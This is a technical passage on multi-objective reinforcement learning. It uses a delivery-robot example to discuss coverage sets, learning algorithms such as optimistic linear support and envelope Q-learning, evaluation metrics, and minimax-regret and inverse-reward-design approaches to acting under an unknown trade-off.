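The definition of a coverage set assumes that each possible owner has a best policy. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind the usual reliance on undominated sets, neither of which is always true: that an agent can optimise any utility function, and that a utility function can express any preference.

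His counterexample to the first needs only one decision. One action yields (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), and the user's utility is

$$u(x, y) = \frac{x}{2} + y + \mathbf{1}_{x>0}$$

where the last term is a bonus of 1 for getting any positive amount of $x$. If the agent chooses the first action with probability $p$, its value vector is $(p, 1-p)$. Its utility under SER is $2 - p/2$ when $p$ is positive, but only 1 when $p$ is zero. Any positive $p$ is worse than a smaller one, and zero is worse than all of them, so no policy is best.

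This function is strictly increasing, so the usual assumption that more is better doesn't prevent the problem. *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, used $1/|x-y|$ in the same decision problem. That example is less convincing because its utility grows without limit, and it counts as increasing only because no outcome in the problem dominates another.

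The robot's owner has the same difficulty if they ask for a safety of more than 7 instead of at least 7. Using D one third of the time no longer qualifies, and any larger share can be reduced slightly to gain speed while still qualifying, so no mixture is best. In practice, the owner loses almost no speed. With D in 34% of runs, average speed is 5.96 and average safety is 7.02, and no acceptable mixture reaches a speed of 6. The sharp threshold is a bigger worry than the missing optimum, because a small error in estimating safety could reduce the owner's utility from nearly 6 to 0.

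Under SER, a continuous utility function guarantees a best policy from a given starting state, because the attainable value vectors form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function always has a maximum on such a set. Continuity is not necessary, since the owner who asks for at least 7 has a discontinuous utility function and still has a best mixture.

Rodriguez-Soto also asks when a single policy is best from every state. His proof for SER covers only utility functions that apply a strictly increasing function to a weighted sum (plus a constant), which rank value vectors exactly as the weighted sum does. Other functions can produce what he calls contradictory policies. In one example, an agent with utility $x^2+y^2$ receives (1, 0) and then chooses between (0, 6) and (4, 4). Judged from the start, (4, 4) is better because the total rewards give a utility of 41 rather than 37, but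 judged from the second state alone, (0, 6) is better, by 36 to 32. The conflict disappears if the user still counts the first reward at the second state, so it matters mainly for users who ignore earlier rewards when they judge a policy partway through a run.

The guarantees are weaker under ESR. In one of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, a user needs some of the first objective, however little, and otherwise gains far more from the second. Because of discounting, the agent does better the longer it delays pursuing the first objective, but it must pursue it eventually, so there is no best time to do so. He argues that continuity again ensures a best policy, provided that policies based only on the current state can produce every return that other policies can. He conjectures that this condition holds but doesn't prove it.

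Even if the condition holds, the result seems too strong, because it guarantees a best policy that ignores past rewards. In the two-step task by Vamplew and Foale described earlier, utility is continuous, yet an agent that remembers its first reward does better than any agent that doesn't. Rodriguez-Soto's proof finds a maximum among policies based only on the current state. It doesn't compare these with policies that use the history, so it appears not to show that the maximum is the best policy overall.

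### Preferences that no utility function represents

Some owners would put safety strictly first and consider speed only to break ties. This lexicographic preference is complete and consistent, but no utility function can represent it when safety and speed vary continuously, as they do if the robot may mix policies. Each safety level would need its own interval of utilities to rank the speeds within it, and these intervals could not overlap. A number line can hold no more non-overlapping intervals than there are whole numbers, and there are more possible safety levels than that.

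This matters less for choosing a policy, because the engineer only needs a function with the same best policies as the user's ranking, not one that reproduces the whole ranking. Rodriguez-Soto calls such a function quasi-representative and proves that one exists if the user can rank every pair of options, the ranking is transitive, and each state has a most preferred policy. The robot's safety-first owner wants D, and any weight on speed below 1/3 selects D, so the convex coverage set already contains the policy this owner wants.

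To elicit preferences, a program must predict both which option the owner likes best and how they rank the rest. At a weight of 0.3, D correctly comes first, but B scores 6.6 and C 6.4, although the safety-first owner prefers C. A program using that weight would wrongly predict the owner's choice between B and C. The function in Rodriguez-Soto's proof is even less informative, since it gives a utility of zero to everything that isn't a best option in some state. His theorem also doesn't cover owners who can't rank every pair of options, such as the one who found weights of 0.3 and 0.5 equally reasonable. For that owner, the engineer can at least keep both B and D.

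### Objectives nobody listed

Roijers and colleagues warn that whether a policy belongs in a coverage set can depend on the distribution over starting states. A robot that moves to another building may therefore need a new set, even if its owner's preferences stay the same.

A missing objective is harder to notice. Suppose E is by far the quietest of the five policies, but the engineer listed only speed and safety. B dominates E on those two, so the engineer discards E. The owner then uses the robot in a hospital at night and discovers that noise matters more than either. Questions about speed and safety can't lead the owner to E, because the engineer discarded it before asking any. If the engineer had scored quietness as a third objective, B would not have dominated E, and E would have stayed in the Pareto coverage set. Delaying the choice keeps options open only for trade-offs among the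 listed objectives.

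## How an agent learns the set of policies

The robot's engineer started with five policies and their scores. Most engineers start with an environment that gives a reward vector at every step. There are far more possible policies than anyone could test, so the agent has to find the coverage set itself.

### One weight vector at a time

If the engineer fixes the weights, finding the best policy is an ordinary single-reward problem. The simplest plan is to solve this problem at each point on a grid of weights. With steps of 0.1, the robot's engineer would solve 11 problems and get D four times, B four times and A three times. The eight repeats are wasted effort, and the engineer would miss any policy that is best only between two grid points.

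Optimistic linear support (OLS) chooses the weights more selectively. *Efficient Methods for Multi-Objective Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Roijers, 2015) describes it as an outer loop around any single-objective solver. OLS starts at the extremes, where the solver returns D with all the weight on safety ($w=0$) and A with all the weight on speed ($w=1$). D is worth $9-7w$ and A is worth $1+9w$, so both are worth 5.5 at $w=0.5$. This is a corner weight, a point where the best known policy changes. After the extremes, OLS solves only at corner weights.

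If an undiscovered policy is an improvement anywhere, the improvement is largest at a corner or an extreme. This is because the policy's utility follows a straight line as $w$ changes, while the best known utility follows a line that bends upwards at every corner. Cheng proved the general version of this result in 1988.

Solving at 0.5 returns B, which is worth 7 there. B ties with D at $w=1/3$ and with A at $w=5/7$, so these are the new corners. To decide which to try first, OLS calculates how much the value at each could still improve. The three solves so far show that no policy has a safety above 9, a speed above 10, or a total above 14. At $w=1/3$, the best vector within these limits is (5, 9), which would be worth 7.67, compared with 6.67 for the best policies already known. At $w=5/7$, it is (10, 4), which would be worth 8.29, compared with 7.43.

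| Solve | Weight on speed | Largest possible gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | unknown | D |
| 2 | 1 | unknown | A |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4 | B |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1 | nothing better |
| 5 | 5/7 | 0.86 | nothing better |

Five solves are enough. The last two find no new policy, but they are needed to show that the set is complete. An engineer short of time could stop after the third and still know that no owner with linear utility would lose more than 1.

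OLS adapts a method that Cheng designed for partially observable problems, in which the agent can't see the true state. Hayes and colleagues explain that the number of objectives in a multi-objective problem corresponds to the number of states in a partially observable one. A method that is too slow for problems with many hidden states can therefore work well for problems with two or three objectives. In that range, according to Roijers, the number of single-objective problems OLS must solve grows only in proportion to the size of the convex coverage set. OLS also benefits directly from any advance in single-objective solvers.

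*Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mossalam, 2016) used deep reinforcement learning as the solver, with a separate neural network for each policy. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) applies the same scheme to power grids. Other work changes how the agent picks or uses corner weights. For example, *Demonstration Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) computes corner weights from recorded demonstrations to match each demonstration with the weights it suits. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) introduces a variant called GPI-LS and proves that it stops after finitely many solves, because a finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies and so finitely many corners. The proof requires a solver that always returns a policy that is optimal or close enough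 to optimal, which deep reinforcement learning rarely guarantees.

### Carrying sets of vectors backwards

An agent can also deal with all the weights in one computation. Ordinary planning methods work backwards: the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the best continuation. With several objectives there may be no single best continuation, so the agent keeps a set $\mathcal{V}(s)$ of value vectors for each state:

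$$\mathcal{Q}(s,a) = \mathbf{r}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathcal{V}(s') \qquad\qquad \mathcal{V}(s) = \text{prune}\Big(\bigcup_{a}\mathcal{Q}(s,a)\Big)$$

Here $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The sum takes one vector from each next state's set, in every possible combination. Pruning then removes the vectors that the coverage set doesn't need.

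Suppose the robot first chooses between a busy corridor, with reward (2, 0), and a detour, with reward (0, 2). From the end of the corridor it can still earn (8, 1), (6, 6) or (2, 5), and from the end of the detour (5, 5) or (2, 7). If we ignore discounting, adding the first reward gives A, B and E through the corridor, and C and D through the detour. But the agent can prune before it adds the first reward. It prunes E at the end of the corridor because (6, 6) dominates (2, 5). It keeps C at the end of the detour because (5, 5) is the better continuation for an owner who cares mostly about speed. If utility is linear, the agent prunes C at the start, where B is also an option.

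Convex hull value iteration (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) repeats this update for every state until the sets stop changing, and keeps only vectors that are best for at least one choice of weights. Hayes and colleagues point out that it needs a model of the environment, although people often describe it as a learning method. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) uses convex hulls in a planner that searches a limited number of steps ahead.

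Pareto Q-learning, from Kristof Van Moffaert and Ann Nowé (2014), learns the sets by trial and error and removes only dominated vectors. For each action it stores the average immediate reward separately from the set of possible future returns, which makes the estimates easier to update when the set changes size. To follow a chosen policy, the robot has to track how much of the policy's value remains. If the owner picks (8, 6), the robot enters the corridor, subtracts the reward of (2, 0) and then looks for a continuation worth (6, 6). If the estimates are noisy, there may be no exact match. With linear utility the robot doesn't need to track the remaining value, because it can apply the owner's weights again in every state.

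The main difficulty is that the sets grow. Suppose a route has ten stretches, and on each the robot can drive fast for a reward of (1, 0) or carefully for (0, 1). With a discount factor of 0.5, the $2^{10}$ possible plans have 1,024 different value vectors. None dominates another, because a plan loses in safety exactly what it gains in speed, so Pareto pruning keeps all 1,024. However, they lie on a straight line, so a convex coverage set needs only the two endpoints. Random transitions add to the work even when few vectors survive. If an action can lead to three places, each with a set of four vectors, the agent must form $4^3 = 64$ combinations for that action before pruning.

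### One network for every weight

Both approaches store policies or vectors separately, which takes a lot of memory in large problems. A single neural network can take the weight vector as an extra input and so represent a different policy for each vector. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* used such a network. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) then changed how the network learns, using a method called envelope Q-learning.

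Let $\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})$ be the network's estimate of the value vector if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts for weights $\mathbf{w}$. After a step with reward $\mathbf{r}$ that leads to $s'$, the older, scalarised update looks for the best next action using the estimates for $\mathbf{w}$ alone. The envelope update also searches the estimates for every other weight vector $\mathbf{w}'$:

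$$(a^*, \mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a',\,\mathbf{w}'}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s',a',\mathbf{w}') \qquad\qquad \mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s',a^*,\mathbf{w}^*)$$

Training then moves $\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})$ towards $\mathbf{y}$.

Suppose the network predicts (2, 9) in the next state when the weight on speed is 0.4, and (8, 6) when it is 0.6. The scalarised update for 0.4 uses (2, 9), which is worth 6.2 at that weight. The envelope update uses (8, 6) instead, because it is worth 6.8 at the same weight. The agent can therefore use behaviour it found for one weight to improve at other weights, without having to find it again.

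Yang and colleagues prove that repeated envelope updates converge to the best utility for every weight. Each update multiplies the largest gap between the current and optimal utility by at most $\gamma$. The proof assumes exact updates, which a neural network doesn't make. Searching all possible weights is also infeasible, so the agent searches a sample. Another difficulty is that the training target jumps when the best vector changes. To deal with this, Yang and colleagues first train the network to predict the vectors accurately, then gradually shift to a second loss that measures only the error in utility. Because the weights don't affect what happens in the environment, the agent can reuse each recorded step with many different weights. On the video game Super Mario Bros., with random weights, Yang and colleagues report about twice the average utility of the scalarised method.

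### How to judge a learned set

A learned set usually contains errors, so researchers need a way to compare sets. Many papers report hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area of all outcomes that lie above a chosen reference point and that some policy in the set matches or beats. Researchers can compute it without assuming anything about the user's weights, which is convenient when the weights are unknown.

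The other common measures start from utility. For a set $S$ and a distribution of users over the weights, expected utility is the average that users get if each picks their favourite policy from $S$. Maximum utility loss is the largest amount that any user loses because a better policy is missing:

$$\text{EU}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\Big[\max_{\pi\in S}\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}^{\pi}\Big] \qquad \text{MUL}(S) = \max_{\mathbf{w}}\Big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}^{\pi} - \max_{\pi\in S}\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}^{\pi}\Big]$$

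These measures can rank sets of policies differently, even in the robot example. Suppose one algorithm learns A, B and D, and another learns B, C and D. The table uses (0, 0) as the reference point and treats every weight between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

| Learned set | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Maximum utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 56 | 7.79 | 0 |
| B, C, D | 57 | 7.50 | 2 |

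The second set has the larger hypervolume, but no owner with linear utility is better off with it. Owners whose weight on speed is above 5/7 are worse off, because they prefer A but can only get B. The ranking also depends on the arbitrary choice of reference point. Moving it from (0, 0) to (0, −1) changes the hypervolumes to 66 and 65, which ranks the first set higher.

*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy* (2022) describes a worse case, in which a diverse set of suboptimal policies has a high hypervolume but a low average utility. Hypervolume can still be useful, however. An owner who requires a safety of at least 7 and won't accept mixtures prefers the second set because it contains C.

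Expected utility requires someone to choose the distribution of users. Spreading the weights evenly is a convention, and an even spread would represent different owners if the units of speed changed. If all real owners have weights between 0.4 and 0.7, B alone gets a perfect score. Maximum utility loss doesn't need a distribution, but it gives one unusual owner as much influence as a thousand ordinary ones. Calculating it also requires the best achievable utility at every weight, which researchers often don't know. OLS with an exact solver at least provides an upper limit on the loss.

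Expected utility seems the best of the three measures for choosing a method to serve users, if there is any evidence about what the users want. Maximum utility loss is a useful check on which users a method might serve badly.

### What recent methods change

Networks trained with linear weights have a limitation that better training can't remove, because linear weights favour the corners of the set of attainable values. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, replace the weighted sum with a smooth version of the Tchebycheff function:

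$$u(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{w}) = -\tau\log\sum_{k}\exp\!\left(\frac{w_k\,(I_k - v_k)}{\tau}\right)$$

$\mathbf{I}$ is the ideal point, which no policy can exceed on any objective. When the smoothing parameter $\tau$ is close to zero, only the largest weighted shortfall counts.

If the robot may randomise and the ideal point is (10, 9), equal weights lead to average scores of about (7.3, 6.3), a little safer than B. Lowering the weight on speed to 1/3 gives (6, 7), the mixture of B and D that suits an owner who wants an average safety of at least 7. Linear weights can't single out that mixture. Kubo and colleagues prove that, for finite problems, every strictly positive weight vector leads to exactly one value vector, which changes smoothly as long as no weight gets too close to zero. An owner could therefore adjust the weights gradually and see gradual changes in the scores. However, the weights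 are no longer an exchange rate between speed and safety. An average of (6, 7) also doesn't help an owner who cares about single runs.

They tested a neural-network version, CMDPI, on eight discrete-action tasks from MO-Gymnasium, a standard benchmark collection. They compared it with PCSAC, a simpler variant of their own; plain linear scalarisation; CAPQL, an older method; PreCo (2025), which also conditions a policy on preferences; and C-MORL (2025), which searches for separate policies. The table shows each method's average rank among the six, where 1 is best.

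| Method | Rank by hypervolume | Rank by expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| CMDPI | 1.75 | 3.12 |
| PCSAC | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| PreCo | 3.75 | 3.38 |
| C-MORL | 4.12 | 3.62 |
| CAPQL | 4.12 | 3.50 |
| Linear scalarisation | 4.25 | 3.88 |

CMDPI is clearly ahead on hypervolume. On expected utility, all six methods rank close to 3.5, the rank they would get if they did not differ, and their confidence intervals overlap. This is roughly what one would expect if the test users have linear utility, as is usual for this measure. In the robot example, adding the mixture at (6, 7) to A, B and D raises hypervolume from 56 to 60 but doesn't benefit owners with linear utility. CMDPI seems most useful for people who want a compromise between the corners, and expected utility under linear weights can't measure how much they gain.

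Kubo and colleagues tested only PCSAC on continuous-control tasks, because the full update is hard to keep stable there. PCSAC had the best ranks among methods that learn a model of the environment. But among methods that don't learn one, it tied with a competitor on hypervolume and came slightly behind it on expected utility. The theory covers finite problems without neural networks.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (Zhang, Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that learns a small number of base policies instead of one policy for every trade-off. If two weight vectors require very different behaviour, training a single policy on one can damage its performance on the other. In each round, the agent draws a weight vector, records some runs and estimates how well each base policy would do on them at that weight vector. It assigns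 each run to the base policy with the highest score and updates each base policy only on its own runs. In use, the agent picks the base policy with the highest estimated utility for the owner's weights.

On three simulated walking robots, the routed ensemble had 3%, 14% and 10% more hypervolume than the best competitor on each. The reported error ranges overlap on all three, so the evidence for any single robot is weak, although the direction is consistent. Assigning runs to base policies at random did much worse on one robot (3.17 million against 5.17 million), which suggests that the routing matters there, not only the extra policies. Hypervolume and average utility diverged widely on the four-legged robot, where the older methods Q-Pensieve and CAPQL had hypervolumes of 18.3 and 8.4 million but almost the same average utility, 175 and 176.

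Zhang and colleagues tried between two and five base policies. Three base policies gave the highest hypervolume on two robots, and five gave the highest on the third. Their theory assumes that mixtures of a few base policies can reproduce the optimal behaviour for every weight. That assumption holds only roughly on the one-legged robot, where going from 3 to 15 base policies cut the approximation error from 0.443 to 0.231. In a controlled test, they moved two goals further apart so that the best policies for them had less in common. Routing made no difference when the goals coincided and helped most when they were far apart.

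Some of the baselines compared with the routed ensemble look weak. On Deep Sea Treasure, a small benchmark in which a submarine trades treasure against travel time, the routed ensemble found 10 distinct outcomes, while envelope Q-learning found one. Yang and colleagues had reported good results for envelope Q-learning on a benchmark of the same name, so the later run may have used poor settings.

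### Where the learned sets fall short

More objectives make every approach harder. A grid with steps of 0.1 has 11 weight vectors for two objectives, 66 for three, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten. OLS avoids the grid, but the number of corners can also grow very quickly. Roijers found that methods that carry sets through the computation typically work better with many objectives, while OLS works better on large problems with few objectives. A network that takes the weights as input has no list to store, but it still has to learn good behaviour across the whole space of weights.

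Randomness in the environment causes problems when utility is non-linear. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) uses a task in which a spaceship delivers a shipment and flies home. On each leg it can take a slow, safe route, a faster one that succeeds 90% of the time, or an instant one that succeeds 85% of the time. The owner wants to keep travel time as low as possible while ensuring that at least 88% of missions succeed. The best deterministic policy takes the faster route out and the safe route home, with an average total travel time of 14.5 units.

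The standard learning algorithm found this policy in 1 of 20 attempts. Once the ship has reached its destination, the faster route home succeeds 90% of the time and seems good enough, so the agent usually chose it. It then had to take the safe route out, which raised the average time to 19.9. To choose correctly, the agent would have to account for the missions that failed before reaching that point. When Ding and colleagues gradually reduced the learning rate to make the estimates more stable, all 20 attempts ended with the inferior policy. With a penalty for failed missions, 10 of 20 attempts found the right policy, but none did when the route had one more stop.

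Ding and colleagues studied an agent that learns a single policy for a known threshold, though they note that the same problems can affect agents that learn a set. An agent that carries the whole set backwards has an advantage because it doesn't have to pick a route home before considering the way out. Linear methods also work if the owner accepts mixtures of policies. They can find one policy that always takes the safe route and another that goes out instantly and returns safely. Using the first in 20% of missions and the second in 80% meets the 88% requirement in an average of 11.2 units of time, which is faster than the best deterministic policy.

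Gaps in the set are harder to notice. Suppose the solver got stuck when OLS called it at $w=0.5$ and returned E, which is worth 4.5 there. This is less than the 5.5 already available from A and D, so OLS would stop and report a complete set. The owner would then choose between a reckless robot and a very slow one without knowing that B exists. Gaps are hard to see for a different reason in a network that takes weights as input, because it produces some behaviour, good or bad, for every weight. The engineer can catch some of these errors by running the network at many weights and checking whether the policy for one weight scores higher at another weight than that other weight's own policy. This won't reveal a policy that the network doesn't produce at any setting.

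Finally, an agent that prepares for every owner spends much of its training on trade-offs that nobody wants. Even if every likely owner needs B, A or D is best for about 62% of weights drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Some of that experience may help the agent learn B, but it can also hinder that learning, as Zhang and colleagues argue. Asking the owner a few questions during training could avoid much of this effort.

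## How to act while the trade-off is still unknown

The delivery robot may have to start work before its owner has answered any questions. The engineer must then commit to one policy, knowing only that the weight vector lies in a set $W$ and perhaps roughly which weights are likely.

### Three rules for choosing

An engineer with a rough idea can write it down as a prior, a probability distribution $P$ over weight vectors, and choose the policy with the highest expected utility:

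$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim P}\big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}^{\pi}\big]$$

Because utility is linear in the weights, this average equals the policy's utility at the average weight vector. Under a uniform prior, the robot's policies therefore get the same scores as with the placeholder weight of 0.5.

Maximin needs no probabilities. The engineer scores each policy at the weight vector that suits it worst and picks the highest score:

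$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mathbf{w}\in W}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}^{\pi}$$

Minimax regret also looks at the worst case, but it measures what the owner loses by not having the policy that suits them best:

$$\arg\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\mathbf{w}\in W}\Big[\max_{\pi'}\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}^{\pi'} - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}^{\pi}\Big]$$

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, credit this rule to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. The rule is attractive because it provides a guarantee that if a policy's maximum regret is $\delta$, no other policy can beat it by more than $\delta$, whatever the owner turns out to want.

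If $w$, the weight on speed, can be anything from 0 to 1, both kinds of worst case occur at one end of the range. The best policy is D at $w=0$, with a score of 9, and A at $w=1$, with a score of 10. B scores 6 at $w=0$ and 8 at $w=1$, so its regrets are 3 and 2.

| Policy | Expected utility (uniform prior) | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5 | 1 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 5 |
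| D | 5.5 | 2 | 8 |
| E | 4.5 | 4 | 6 |

B is the best choice under every rule, but a robot that may randomise can achieve a slightly lower maximum regret. If it uses D with probability $p$ and B otherwise, its expected regret is $3(1-p)$ at $w=0$ and $2+6p$ at $w=1$. These are equal at $p=1/9$, where the maximum is 2 2/3. The improvement holds only on average, since an owner who cares only about speed still loses 8 in every run that uses D.

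The rules agree partly by luck. Suppose the owner rules out weights above 0.6, and the engineer treats the remaining weights as equally likely.

| Policy | Expected utility | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.7 | 1 | 8 |
| B | 6.6 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 6.4 | 5.8 | 2 |
| D | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| E | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4 |

D is now best by expected utility, B by maximin and C by minimax regret. C isn't in the convex coverage set, so the engineer may have discarded it. But it is never more than 2 points below the best option, which makes it attractive to someone who must commit before knowing the weight. Mixing also removes the need for C here, because using D in 5/9 of runs and B in the rest lowers the maximum regret to 1 1/3.

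### Computing the regret rule

With five policies, a table is enough to find the minimax-regret policy. In a large problem, finding it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) shows how undominated policies make the computation easier. It covers an unknown ordinary reward function that satisfies linear constraints, such as upper and lower bounds on each reward. An unknown weight vector is a special case with few unknown numbers.

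The problem can be treated as a game against an adversary who sees the robot's policy, then picks a reward function and a policy that does better under it. The adversary causes the most regret by picking an optimal policy for that reward function, so the program has to consider only undominated policies. The program keeps a list of these pairs of reward functions and policies, and finds the robot policy with the smallest maximum regret against the list. It then checks whether any undominated policy, paired with some reward function, would cause higher regret. If so, it adds that pair to the list and repeats.

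Suppose the list starts with D at $w=0$. The program returns D, which has no regret there. The worst challenge to D is A at $w=1$, where D's regret is 8. With both challenges on the list, the program returns the mixture of B and D from above. That mixture's regret is at most 2 2/3 under any challenge, so the program stops after two rounds.

Regan and Boutilier's πWitness algorithm, adapted from a method for partially observable problems, finds the undominated policies. It takes a policy already on the list, changes its action in one state, and checks whether the changed policy would be better than everything on the list under some possible reward function. If so, πWitness finds the optimal policy for that reward function and adds it to the list. Regan and Boutilier prove that whenever the list is incomplete, at least one policy on it has a one-state change that passes this test.

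On random problems with three to seven states, their method took roughly a tenth of the time of their earlier one, which didn't use undominated policies. The number of unknown rewards limits the method. When rewards depended on two yes-or-no features, going from 4 to 64 states raised the average number of undominated policies only from about 3 to 11. But with 64 states, going from two to eight unknown reward values raised that average from 2 to 6,116, and πWitness's running time from about a second to over 22 hours. The method should easily handle a robot with two or three objectives, but it may not handle one with eight.

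An incomplete list may be good enough. If the best policy on the list is always within $\epsilon$ of the true optimum, the resulting policy's maximum regret is within $2\epsilon$ of the smallest possible. In tests with 256 states and six unknown reward values, 500 policies brought the relative error in the computed regret below 2%. Finding those policies took under two hours on average, but the engineer can do it in advance. Each regret computation then took under 0.4 seconds.

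The follow-up work is more pessimistic about listing every undominated policy. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier (2011) say that the set of undominated policies is generally so large that its size undermines the advantage of using it, and they add and prune policies as the user supplies information. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) still describes listing the set as a challenge.

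*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) also allows the environment's transition probabilities to be uncertain. Its algorithm works backwards through the problem and is exact if the uncertainties in different parts of the problem are independent. They are not independent when the trade-off is unknown, because the same weight applies at every step. For such cases, the paper provides an approximation that becomes more accurate with more computation.

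### Treating a stated weight as evidence

Often the engineer does have a weight, but a doubtful one, such as the robot's placeholder of 0.5. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that an agent should treat a written reward function as evidence about what its designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in that environment. If $\tilde{\mathbf{w}}$ is the weight vector the designer wrote and $\mathbf{w}^*$ is the true one, then

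$$P(\tilde{\mathbf{w}}\mid\mathbf{w}^*)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbf{w}^*\cdot\tilde{\boldsymbol{\phi}}\big)\qquad\qquad P(\mathbf{w}^*\mid\tilde{\mathbf{w}})\propto\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbf{w}^*\cdot\tilde{\boldsymbol{\phi}}\big)}{Z(\mathbf{w}^*)}\,P(\mathbf{w}^*)$$

Here $\tilde{\boldsymbol{\phi}}$ lists the average feature totals (for example, how much grass the agent crosses) that result from optimising $\tilde{\mathbf{w}}$ in the training environment, and $\beta$ is high for a skilled designer. $Z(\mathbf{w}^*)$ sums the same exponential over every weight vector the designer could have written. Each term requires solving a planning problem, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the sum by sampling or by treating the agent's own training behaviour as expert demonstrations.

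For the delivery robot, a weight of 0.5 produces B, but so does any weight between 1/3 and 5/7. If the designer is nearly perfect and the prior is uniform, the robot learns only that the true weight is somewhere in that range. Suppose it moves to a building with two routes, one scoring (10, 2) and the other (5, 6). Taken literally, 0.5 favours the fast route, by 6 to 5.5. At the worst weight in the range, however, the fast route is worth only 4.7 and the safe one 5.3, so a cautious robot goes the safe way. (Minimax regret would still favour the fast route, whose maximum regret is 1 against 2.4.)

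Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in Lavaland, a grid world where a robot must reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also had 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten about. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw sensor readings whose distribution depended on the terrain. They measured the fraction of runs in which the robot touched lava.

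The cautious robot touched lava substantially less often than one that took the stated reward literally. It also did better in a version where lava looked like the target to one of two sensors. Both robots did much worse when the designer's reward used the output of a terrain classifier, since the classifier could mistake lava for the target. No human designers took part, and the stated rewards were random in the simple versions and fixed in the harder ones. The experiment therefore shows that the inference works when designers err roughly as the model assumes, but it doesn't show whether real designers err that way.

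Inference alone would not have kept the robot off the lava, because a robot that maximises expected reward under the inferred distribution behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore added a second part to the method, in which they drew samples from the distribution and had the robot plan for the worst one. Choosing the worst sample separately at each step worked much better than choosing one for a whole route, probably because each sample then has to be right about only one kind of terrain.

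Choosing the worst-case weight separately at each step seems too harsh for a trade-off. A route that alternates between stretches worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) earns (5, 5) over ten stretches. Any owner with linear utility values that total at 5, yet the route's worst case is 0 if the weight may change at every stretch. Regan and Boutilier also avoid step-by-step calculations because these would give the adversary too much power.

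Among later versions, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only that Bayesian inference over the possible rewards be feasible, so the true reward doesn't have to be linear. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes caution as preferring actions whose reward varies little across the sampled weights.

### The choice of units and priors

None of the three rules is as neutral as its formula suggests, because a change of units can affect them all. Suppose the engineer records speed in units a fifth as large and leaves the range of weights and the uniform prior as they were:

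| Rule | Original units | Speed in smaller units |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | B | A (25.5, against 23 for B) |
| Maximin | B | D (worst case 9, against 6 for B) |
| Minimax regret | B | A (maximum regret 8, against 10 for B) |

The same change pushes maximin towards the most cautious policy and minimax regret towards the most reckless. Maximin ranks policies by the lower of their two scores, which is now always safety, while minimax regret ranks them by the larger of their two shortfalls, which is now usually speed.

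Converting the prior along with the units does not solve the problem with expected utility. Boutilier (2003) shows that decisions based on expected utility over uncertain utility functions depend on how each function is represented. Doubling a possible owner's utility function changes none of that owner's choices, but it doubles their influence on the average. Requiring converted weights to sum to 1 has a similar effect. If speed is measured in units a twentieth as large, this requirement inflates the utilities of owners who care about speed, and the robot switches from B to A even if the engineer converts every weight correctly.

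A common reply is to rescale each objective to run from 0 to 1, as decision analysts do. This makes the units irrelevant, but the robot's choice depends on which policies are available. If a regulator bans A, the maximum regrets on the rescaled objectives are 0.75 for B, 0.5 for C and 1 for D. The robot switches from B to C, although neither policy has changed. Rescaling is only part of the cause, since the ban would leave B and C tied at 3 even in the original units. There seems to be no purely technical fix, because a good common scale would already have to reflect the owner's trade-off.

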